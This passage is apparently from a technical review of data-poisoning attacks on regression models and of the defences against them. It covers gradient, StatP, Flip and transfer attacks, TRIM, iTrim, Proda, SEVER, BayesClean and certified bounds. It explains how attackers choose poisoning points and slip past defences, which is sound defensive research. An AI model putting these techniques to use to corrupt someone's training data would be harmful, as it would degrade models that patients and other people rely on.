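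It makes sense that so little was lost, because a gradient attack on linear regression needs only averages from the data, and two samples from the same source have similar averages if they contain enough records per column. Small errors in these averages also barely weaken the attack, because the damage changes slowly around the best position for a poisoning point. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the victim has five points at $x = 0.2$ to $1.0$. Suppose the attacker has five others on the same line, at $x = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7$ and $0.9$. They would put a poisoning point with response 1 at $x = 0.702$ instead of 0.747, and the victim's clean MSE would be 0.0126 instead of 0.0127.

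Both extremes in the table come from the house data, which has the fewest records per column. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain either, and say only that the ridge result deserves further study.

The ratio of 0.48 probably reflects rare categories. A kind of roof that appears once in the substitute data may appear five times in the victim's data, where its weight is much harder to shift. The best attack on ridge for this dataset also maximised error on the training data, which makes the poisoning points depend even more on that sample. The statistical attack, which uses only the mean and covariance, kept 89% of its effect. The original gradient attack multiplied the clean MSE by 60, so even the transferred version would have multiplied it by about 29, if both figures refer to the same poisoning rate.

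The ratio of 1.78 for LASSO probably means the original search stopped at a poor local optimum and the substitute data gave gradient ascent better starting points. The figures also average only five runs, so one or two lucky runs could account for part of the difference.

The attack of Wen and colleagues can also use either the victim's data or a substitute, but they don't report results separately for each setting. They also describe the attacker inconsistently, stating first that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and then that the attacker has no information about it.

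### A surrogate model

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the training data but not the learning algorithm. They computed poisoning points for each of their three spam and ransomware classifiers and used those points against the other two.

Points computed on Adaline or logistic regression had a very similar effect on the other linear model. They did less harm to the small neural network, though its error still rose noticeably. Points computed on the network did much less damage to the linear models. This may be because a network can bend its decision boundary around a few points, so the points that harm it most may depend on bends that a linear model can't make.

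The researchers then repeated the test on images of handwritten digits. Ten poisoning points computed on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. Ten computed on the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did, as expected, since the attack had barely changed the images. The white-box attack on the network hardly worked either, so the experiment can't show whether a better attack would transfer.

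### Why poisoning points transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by comparing two gradients. Let $\hat{g}$ be the gradient of the clean loss that the attacker computes on the surrogate model, and $g$ the true gradient for the victim's model. If the attacker moves a poisoning point a short distance $\epsilon$ along $\hat{g}$, the victim's clean loss rises by about

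$$\epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. A white-box attacker moves along $g$ itself and gains $\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert$, so $\cos\varphi$ is the share of the white-box gain that survives the transfer. It can be negative. When the attacker in the line example assumed no penalty but the victim used ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$, the two gradients had opposite signs and the attack made the model more accurate.

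The formula separates the victim's weakness, $\lVert g \rVert$, from the quality of the surrogate, $\cos\varphi$. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training sample to another. If it varies a lot, the attacker may optimise towards a maximum that doesn't exist in the victim's loss.

They tested this on images of the digits 8 and 9, with 500 training images and poisoning rates up to 20%. The surrogates were SVMs, logistic regression and a ridge classifier, each with a weak and a strong penalty on the weights. The results mostly agreed with the theory:

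- Weakly penalised victims were easier to poison than strongly penalised ones of the same type.
- The best surrogate usually had a penalty about as strong as the victim's, although strongly penalised logistic and ridge surrogates worked well against linear models in general.
- The better the gradients aligned, the more of the white-box damage the transferred attack achieved.

Variation in the surrogate's loss mattered less for poisoning, and the SVM surrogates with more variable losses actually did better.

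Some transferred attacks did more damage than the white-box attack. The formula rules this out over short distances, because a cosine can't exceed 1, but over longer distances a smoother surrogate can help the attacker avoid a poor local optimum. Something similar may have happened with LASSO on the house data.

An attacker can't measure $\varphi$ without the victim's model. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise finding out how strong the victim's penalty is and matching it. For linear regression, cross-validation on substitute data should often give a reasonable estimate of that strength.

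They also used neural networks and random forests as victims, though not as surrogates. The random forests were fairly robust, and so were the networks, at least against points from strongly penalised linear surrogates. The researchers suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit the unusual poisoning points without changing their other predictions. They didn't run a white-box attack on the networks, which they considered an open problem, so we can't tell how much of the possible damage the transferred points did. The paper describes only one training set for the poisoning tests, so the surrogates may have been trained on the victim's own data.

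A second experiment, on photographs of faces, broadly confirmed these findings. However, it showed no clear difference between weakly and strongly penalised surrogates, perhaps because there were only 300 training images.

In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Biggio and colleagues later attacked linear classifiers without using the victim's training data or training any model. Their attacker uses substitute images to construct a very typical example of one class and labels it as another. Each poisoning image is a weighted sum of a few real images, and the attacker adjusts only the weights. For images of digits, about 15 weights were enough, so the attacker didn't have to adjust all 784 pixels individually.

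At poisoning rates up to 20%, this attack did about as much damage as the white-box gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's penalty was weak. For logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it took nine seconds, while the gradient attack took more than four and a half hours. Weakly penalised models were again easier to poison, which supports the part of the theory about $\lVert g \rVert$. Cinà and colleagues didn't measure how well gradients aligned, so their results don't test the part about $\cos\varphi$.

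### The statistical attack

In StatP, a statistical attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker draws random points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then queries the victim's model for its prediction at each point and sets the response to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from that prediction.

Points where the model predicts a high value therefore get a response of 0, and points where it predicts a low value get 1. Together they push the model towards the reverse of the relationship it has learned. Rounding to the corners gives the points leverage, but because the attacker rounds each column separately, it can also produce impossible points, such as a house in two districts or in none.

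In the line example, the clean features average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Just over a third of the draws would round to $x = 0$, where a point has no effect on a line through the origin. The rest would round to $x = 1$, where a single poisoning point does about 85% of the maximum damage.

The gradient attack did clearly better than StatP in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset that Jagielski and colleagues plotted for ridge and LASSO. StatP roughly matched it against ridge regression on the warfarin and loan data, did better against LASSO on the loan data, and took a tiny fraction of the time.

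The StatP attacker knows a lot, although Jagielski and colleagues present the attack as one that needs little knowledge. With enough queries and a guess at $\lambda$ and the number of records, this attacker would have nearly everything that a gradient attack on linear regression needs. Comparing StatP with the gradient attack therefore mostly measures the value of optimisation rather than the value of inside information.

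Müller and colleagues object that attackers may not have access to the trained model. An attacker with substitute data could train a surrogate model and query it instead. Against linear regression, this should work nearly as well, because the attacker only needs to know whether each prediction is closer to 0 or 1.

### Flipping extreme responses

Müller and colleagues' Flip attack requires only some substitute records and the permitted range of the response, with no queries or model. The attacker calculates how far each record's response is from the more distant end of the range and selects the records with the largest distances. They then move each selected response to the end farther from it and leave the features unchanged. For example, the record of a patient on a very low dose of warfarin is changed to show the highest permitted dose.

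(The published pseudocode decides which way to flip by comparing the response with half the width of the range. This works if the range starts at zero, as it does in the experiments. For a range from 10 to 20, it would send every response to 10. The comparison should use the midpoint.)

Jagielski and colleagues' gradient attack starts in almost the same way, by copying random records and moving their responses to 0 or 1. Flip chooses records by their responses and skips the optimisation, so it can miss good positions. In the line example, the attacker would change the point $(0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.2, 1)$, which gives a clean MSE of 0.0028, only 22% of the maximum, because the point has the most extreme response but the least leverage. The error is this low partly because the line must pass through the origin. In a model with a bias, records with extreme responses often have unusual features too,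 which gives them more leverage.

#### Why StatP fails on curved models

Flip's main advantage is that it also works on nonlinear models. By contrast, when Müller and colleagues used StatP to poison 10% of the training data, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. They attribute this to how rarely clean records lie in the corners of the feature range. Poison points there tilt a linear model's flat plane everywhere, but a nonlinear model can bend to fit them and leave its predictions for ordinary records almost unchanged.

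Flip places records with false responses near the clean records in feature space. If two records have identical features but responses of 0.1 and 1, any model must make the same prediction for both, and 0.55 minimises the squared error. The attacker's records are only similar to the victim's, so a sufficiently flexible network could still fit both, but its predictions would have to change sharply over short distances.

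#### Two per cent of the warfarin data

Müller and colleagues tested Flip on the warfarin data at a poisoning rate of 2%, roughly what a single contributor could reach. The table shows the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, without squaring), presumably in mg a week. The last column shows the relative fall in the number of patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the correct one.

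| Model | Clean error | Poisoned error | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1% |
| Median of the seven | 8.49 | 11.07 | 21% |

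The median error rose by nearly a third. The neural network's error rose by 23%, but the network was less accurate than ridge regression both before and after the attack. Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, barely changed.

A few points can do this partly because the response range is so wide. Suppose the average dose is 30 mg a week and the highest permitted dose is 300 mg. In the constant-prediction model, giving 2% of the training records the highest dose would raise everyone's predicted dose by $0.02 \times 270 = 5.4$ mg. A narrower range would protect patients better, as long as it still included the few who need high doses.

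#### Results on 26 datasets

Müller and colleagues repeated the test on 26 datasets, including the three from the 2018 study. They gave the attacker a quarter of each dataset as substitute data, trained the victim model on 60% and tested it on the remaining 15%. After the poisoning, they retuned the model's settings by cross-validation, as a real analyst would.

At a poisoning rate of 4%, the MSE of most models doubled, and it kept rising roughly in a straight line up to 10%. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which are both less sensitive to outliers. (Most models had a clean MSE of about 0.003 in this test, far below the 0.051 reported for the network in the StatP test, so one of these figures may be a misprint.)

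Flip also did more damage than StatP on average across four linear and three nonlinear models. StatP hardly affects the nonlinear models, so the average doesn't show which attack is better against linear regression. Müller and colleagues did not compare Flip with the gradient attack.

### How much white-box access adds

For linear regression with many records per column, access to the victim's records seems to help an attacker very little. Substitute data worked just as well for the gradient attack on the warfarin and loan datasets. With few records per column, as in the house data, access might double the damage, but the LASSO result on that dataset suggests the opposite, and the search was too unreliable to tell.

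The value of knowing the algorithm is harder to assess, because none of these studies tested gradient-based points computed for one regression method against another. Such points would probably transfer well between ridge, LASSO and the elastic net if the penalties had similar effects on the weights, since all three methods use the same totals. The classifier results also suggest that the points would transfer.

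In all the experiments, the attacker knew the features. This may not matter much in practice, because contributors usually submit raw records and the victim then encodes them. An attacker who applies Flip to raw patient records doesn't need to know how the hospital will turn them into features.

No one seems to have directly compared attacks with and without white-box knowledge on neural networks that predict numbers. The attacker of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues knows the victim's model and training data, while the Flip attacker knows neither. Both groups attacked networks on loan data, but they used different networks and error measures, so their results can't be used to measure how much the extra knowledge helps. Running both attacks on the same network at the same poisoning rate would allow that comparison. Flip takes almost no computing time, so there would be little reason to use a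 white-box attack that did no better.

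## How well defences limit the damage

An attack that only maximises MSE tends to produce extreme poisoning points, because large deviations raise squared error disproportionately and the attack's objective doesn't penalise conspicuous points. In the example of a line through the origin, the most damaging point, (0.747, 1), ends up about 0.5 from the poisoned line, while every clean point is within 0.17 of it. A defender can therefore look for training points with large residuals, which are the gaps between the response and the model's prediction.

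### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues built their defence, TRIM, on this idea. It takes the poisoned training set of $N$ points and the number $n$ of points that are clean, and works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of all $N$ points under this model.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops falling.

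In the line example, TRIM keeps five of the six points. Whichever five it starts with, it discards the poisoning point in the first round and recovers the clean slope of 0.5.

TRIM always stops because the loss falls in every round except the last and there are only finitely many ways to choose $n$ points. In the 2018 experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

### What the guarantee covers

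TRIM searches for the $n$ points, and the model fitted to them, that together give the lowest possible loss. Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the model $\hat\theta$ that achieves this minimum. Let $\alpha = p/n$ be the number of poisoning points per clean point. For ordinary least squares, some set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\text{MSE}(D_{tr}, \theta_0)$$

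where $\theta_0$ is the clean model. The reasoning is short. Keeping exactly the clean points is one of the available choices, so the best choice has a total squared error no higher than the clean model's. At least $n-p$ of the kept points must be clean, and their share of the total can't exceed the total. Dividing by $n-p$ instead of $n$ gives the factor.

Jagielski and colleagues state that this factor is at most 1.25 for $\alpha$ up to 20%. Their highest poisoning rate, 20% of the whole training set, corresponds to $\alpha = 25\%$ and a factor of 1.33. For ridge, LASSO and the elastic net, the right-hand side also includes the penalty, which weakens the bound.

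The bound applies to the global minimum, and TRIM may stop at a local one. Suppose the attacker in the line example adds two poisoning points at (1, 1), a rate of 29%. TRIM now keeps five of seven points and has 21 possible starting sets. From 14 of them it recovers the clean line. From the other seven it settles on the two poisoning points and the three clean points nearest the origin:

| | Slope | Clean MSE |
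|---|---|---|
| TRIM, good start | 0.500 | 0 |
| No defence | 0.738 | 0.025 |
| TRIM, bad start | 0.891 | 0.067 |

If TRIM starts from a bad initial fit, the line passes so close to the poisoning points that the two outermost clean points have larger residuals, and TRIM discards those instead. The defended model is then worse than the undefended one. Running TRIM from several starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would solve the problem here, but no efficient method is guaranteed to find the global minimum in general.

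The bound also leaves out up to $p$ clean points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on $D'$ should be close to the error on all the clean data, but $D'$ depends on the fitted model and may omit the points it predicts worst. For example, if false sales outnumber genuine ones in a small district, the best fit may discard the genuine ones. The model would then misprice every house there, and the bound would still hold.

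### The 2018 tests

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with three older methods:

- **Huber regression** penalises small residuals by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so outliers pull less.
- **RANSAC** fits the model to a random sample, counts how many points lie far from it, and tries another sample if there are too many.
- **RONI** (Reject On Negative Impact) trains the model with and without each point and rejects points that make predictions worse on a small validation sample.

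The results for ridge regression on the house data show how much they differed:

| Defence | MSE relative to the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60 times |
| Huber regression | 198 times |
| RONI | 71 times |
| RANSAC | 4.7 times |
| TRIM | within 1% |

TRIM kept the MSE no more than 1% above the clean model's for both ridge and LASSO on all three datasets. For LASSO on the house data, the MSE was 6.4% lower than the clean model's, perhaps because TRIM also removed some unusual genuine sales. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.9 for Huber regression and 15.7 for RONI.

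Jagielski and colleagues say the older methods failed because the poisoning points resemble clean ones. This seems inconsistent with TRIM's success, which depends on the poisoning points having large residuals. Leverage probably explains Huber regression's failure better. A point's effect on a weight is its residual times the feature's value, and Huber regression limits only the residual. This would also explain why it worked so well against the Flip attack, which leaves features unchanged. RONI fails because a single point among hundreds has little effect. RANSAC needs a sample that contains no poisoning points but is large enough to fit the model. On the house data, at a 20% poisoning rate, even a sample of 25 records has only a 0.4% chance of containing no poisoning points, and 25 records are far too few to fit 275 columns.

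A fifth method, published by Chen and colleagues in 2013, has a proven guarantee for data whose features are uncorrelated and follow a well-behaved distribution. These datasets don't meet those conditions, and the method raised the MSE to as much as 63,087 times its value with no defence.

These tests favoured TRIM because the attacker had not planned for any defence and the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoning points.

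### Guessing the poisoning rate

TRIM needs an estimate of the poisoning rate, which a real defender doesn't know, and this is Müller and colleagues' main criticism of it. They poisoned 4% of the warfarin, loan and house data and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10%. Test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. When the rate was set too low, TRIM left poisoning points in the data, and when it was set too high, TRIM removed useful clean records.

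iTrim, an improved version of TRIM, estimates the poisoning rate. It runs TRIM at a series of assumed rates and records the training error on the points kept each time. This error falls steeply while poisoning points remain to be removed, then levels off. iTrim chooses the first rate at which the error differs by less than 0.001 from its value at the previous rate. Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well.

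iTrim's published rule for estimating the poisoning rate overshoots by one step. If the true rate is 4% and the candidate rates are two percentage points apart, the error levels off at 4%, but the first small difference in error is between 4% and 6%, so iTrim chooses 6%. For the same reason, it never chooses zero, so it discards some records even from clean data.

This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. When Müller and colleagues poisoned 2% of the warfarin data with Flip, iTrim lowered the median error of seven models from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the 8.49 measured without poisoning. The number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose also returned to normal. The neural network's error, 9.86, was slightly below its clean value. Support vector regression recovered least, and its error stayed 3% above its clean value.

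TRIM and iTrim were then tested on 26 datasets with poisoning rates up to 10%. TRIM assumed a rate of 14%, while iTrim searched for the rate among values up to 14%. Both reduced the damage, but iTrim consistently did better, especially when the true rate was far below 14%. iTrim took 1.6 minutes per run on average. All these tests used the Flip attack, and poisoning points with smaller errors than Flip's would make the levelling-off that iTrim looks for harder to detect.

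### Proda and SEVER

Wen and colleagues designed Proda to avoid TRIM's dependence on a single random start. The defender draws many small groups of $\gamma$ points and fits a model to each. For each model, the defender finds the $n$ points closest to it, refits the model to them, and finally keeps the fit with the lowest MSE. With enough groups, at least one will almost certainly contain only clean points. At a poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the number of groups $\beta$ must satisfy

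$$\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^\gamma\right)^\beta < 10^{-5}$$

where $10^{-5}$ is the accepted chance that every group contains a poisoning point. (The published pseudocode uses a different formula for $\beta$, which gives far less than one group.)

Each group needs at least one more point than there are features. With five features, six points per group and a poisoning rate of 20%, 38 groups are enough. The full house data has 275 columns, so each group needs 276 points, and Proda would need about $6 \times 10^{27}$ groups. TRIM handled all 275 columns in a fiftieth of a second. Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only the first three to eight features of each dataset, citing computational limits. They describe it as much faster than TRIM, whose worst case is exponential, but they don't account for how fast the number of groups grows with the number of features.

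In tests by Wen and colleagues, Proda did worse than TRIM on most datasets when the groups were small and about as well when they were large. Both defences had a lower MSE than the model trained on clean data, which suggests that the tests measured error on the points each defence had kept. Since both methods keep points because their errors are small, a low MSE on those points is weak evidence that either model predicts well. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming a poisoning rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown.

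SEVER, published by Diakonikolas and colleagues in 2019, uses gradients instead of residuals. The defender fits the model and computes the gradient of each training point's loss with respect to the parameters. The defender then uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes the points whose gradients lie farthest out along it, and refits the model. Because the gradient also depends on the features, a poisoning point with extreme feature values can stand out even if its residual is moderate.

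### The penalty as a defence

Every defence so far removes or discounts points. The penalty $\lambda$ instead limits how much poisoning points can inflate the weights. Its strength matters a great deal, as ridge regression on the line example shows. The table gives the clean MSE with no poisoning point, and with each of the two points at which the gradient attack can end:

| Penalty | No attack | Point at (0.747, 1) | Point at (1, 0) |
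|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0.0127 | 0.0107 |
| $\lambda = 0.31$ | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0241 |
| Tuned on trusted data | 0 | 0 | 0.0107 |

A victim who tunes $\lambda$ on trusted clean data would choose 0 without an attack. After the first attack, the victim would choose 0.31, which completely undoes the damage. The second attack flattens the line, and a penalty would flatten it further, so the best choice is again 0. An attacker who expects retuning would therefore choose the second attack, (1, 0), and do only about 16% less damage than the maximum possible against a fixed $\lambda = 0$. In models with many features, poisoning more often inflates weights, so the penalty should help more.

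In 2020, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues modelled this interaction as a contest in which the attacker chooses poisoning points to raise the error on a trusted validation set and the victim chooses $\lambda$ to lower it. They compared this with keeping $\lambda$ fixed, using logistic regression on three pairs of image classes. With a very small fixed $\lambda$, or one chosen by cross-validation on clean data, the error rose sharply under attack. A very large $\lambda$ kept the error stable but made it noticeably higher when there was no attack. Tuning $\lambda$ on the trusted set gave an error as low as the cross-validated $\lambda$ when there was no poisoning, and nearly as low as the very large $\lambda$ under heavy poisoning.

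They found the same pattern in a network with 266,433 parameters that distinguishes photographs of dogs and fish. With almost no penalty, poisoning 16.6% of the training data raised the network's test error to as much as 12%. With a separate tuned penalty for each layer, the error rose moderately, then levelled off once about 10% of the data was poisoned. The penalties on the later layers grew fastest, which suggests that the attack mainly affected those layers. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to the LASSO penalty and more datasets, and again found that a fixed $\lambda$ makes models look either too fragile or needlessly inaccurate.

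Both studies cover only classifiers, but the finding also applies to the group's later work on regression. In their 2026 experiments, they kept $\lambda$ at zero at every poisoning rate. By their earlier argument, this probably overstates the damage to a victim who retunes $\lambda$.

### Poisoning points close to clean data

TRIM, iTrim and Proda all assume that poisoning points fit the model worse than clean ones. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker accepts less damage to keep the poisoning points close to the clean data. Against these attacks, TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression often left the model with a higher error than no defence. This happened with both linear regression and neural networks, and on the loan data the defences did worse for the network than for the linear model.

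Some defences also backfired against attackers who made no effort to hide, helping at low poisoning rates (for example, below 15%) but doing harm at higher ones. The researchers suspect that heavy poisoning pulls the model so far that clean points have larger errors than poisoning points, as happened to TRIM after a bad start in the line example. In an artificial example with one feature, TRIM began to miss poisoning points when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though it was given their number.

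The defences' settings explain part of their poor results. Because the poisoning rates went up to 45%, the researchers set the defences that need to be told how many points to reject to remove 40% of the training points at every poisoning rate. At the lowest rate, 7.5%, such a defence discards more than a third of the clean records even if it catches every poisoning point. Müller and colleagues had already shown that overestimating the poisoning rate hurts TRIM. But Huber regression has no such setting, and it still did badly on every dataset except the household appliances one.

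The attacks that cause more error with a defence than without one don't necessarily do the most harm, because they cause less error than other attacks when there is no defence.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, which doesn't need an estimate of the poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a range of uncertainty as well as a value. The variance of a prediction at $x$ is

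$$\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + x^\top S\, x$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the scatter of the responses around the model, and $S$ describes how uncertain the weights are. The defender estimates both from the poisoned data, and then rejects points whose responses lie too many standard deviations from the prediction.

Poisoning points that don't fit the clean pattern increase BayesClean's noise estimate, so its accepted range widens as the attack grows. It therefore rejects points less readily, whereas a defence with a fixed quota keeps rejecting the same number even when its model has shifted. In the artificial example, BayesClean still filtered out the poisoning points at a poisoning rate of 30%.

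On the four real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with TRIM, SEVER and Proda when poisoning rates were low and attackers did not try to avoid detection. It did better than most of them at rates above 20–30%, including when attackers did try to avoid detection. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted records, also did well except on the Boston housing data.

BayesClean also needs the right setting for how far a response can be from the prediction and still be accepted. The researchers set this to half a standard deviation on all four datasets. If clean errors follow a bell curve, only about 38% of clean points lie that close to the prediction, so the defence would discard most of an unpoisoned dataset. (The printed rule compares absolute values, so taken literally it also accepts responses far below a positive prediction, but the researchers clearly intend a range on both sides.) They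 didn't test an attacker who knew about BayesClean.

BayesClean's results on neural networks were weaker. It again compared well with the other defences, particularly at high poisoning rates, but networks protected by any of these methods often had a higher error than unprotected ones. BayesClean uses a linear model to judge points, so it probably also rejects genuine records that follow a curve the network could have learned.

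### Certified bounds

A certificate proves a limit on the damage that no attacker with a given budget can exceed.

For linear regression, the limit on the damage is sometimes easy to calculate exactly. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) gives a method for determining with certainty whether changes to the training data could alter a particular prediction. The calculation is simplest if the attacker can change only responses, because each ordinary least squares prediction is then a weighted sum of the responses with fixed weights. In the line example, the prediction at $x = 1$ is $\sum x_i y_i / 2.2$. The largest weight is $1/2.2$, so an attacker who can change one response by up to 0.1 can move this prediction by at most about 0.045.

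Hammoudeh (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, certifies individual predictions for any type of model. In the simplest version of such a scheme, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and predicts the median of their outputs. Each poisoning point can corrupt only one model. Suppose 80 of 101 models value a house below $300,000. To push the median to $300,000 or more, the attacker must corrupt at least 30 models, which takes at least 30 poisoning points.

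In tests on regression and classification data, Hammoudeh could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when an attacker corrupted 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker corrupted 4%. An MSE bound based on this method would have to assume the worst-case error for the other predictions, which have no guarantee. The method also needs plenty of data because it splits the training set among models. Dividing the 467 house records used for training in 2018 among 101 models would leave fewer than five for each.

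Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, bound the error of a single model, including a neural network. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks an interval for every parameter that contains all the values an attacker could cause. At each training step, the defender calculates the lowest and highest possible gradient, given the current intervals and the worst changes the attacker could make to a limited number of records. The new intervals follow from these extremes:

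$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \eta\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \eta\, g_L$$

Here $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$ are the lower and upper limits on the parameters, and $g_L$ and $g_U$ are the limits on the gradient. After training, the highest MSE for any parameters between $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$ is an upper bound on the damage. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the data, the initial weights and the order of the batches, so the defender doesn't need to guess what the attacker knows.

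If the attacker can add arbitrary records instead of making limited changes to existing ones, the victim must also cap each record's gradient during training. In that case, the paper's statement that the method leaves the learning algorithm unmodified does not hold.

The constant-prediction model shows how the intervals behave. Take 100 responses that average 0.3, and let the attacker change up to 20 of them by up to 0.25 each. The average can then lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35. Training starts at $b = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.4:

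| Training step | Values the attacker can really cause | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 to 0.280 | 0.200 to 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.240 to 0.336 | 0.176 to 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.248 to 0.347 | 0.056 to 0.539 |

After three steps, the attacker can leave the clean MSE at most 0.0027 above its minimum, but the certificate's bound is 0.060, about 22 times as high. The interval grows too fast because each update combines the highest parameter value with the gradient at the lowest one, although the two can't occur together. In models with many parameters, the method also picks the worst records separately for each parameter, which no real attack could do. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts can make the bounds loose. By the fifth step in this example, the interval is wider than the range of responses, which makes the certificate useless.
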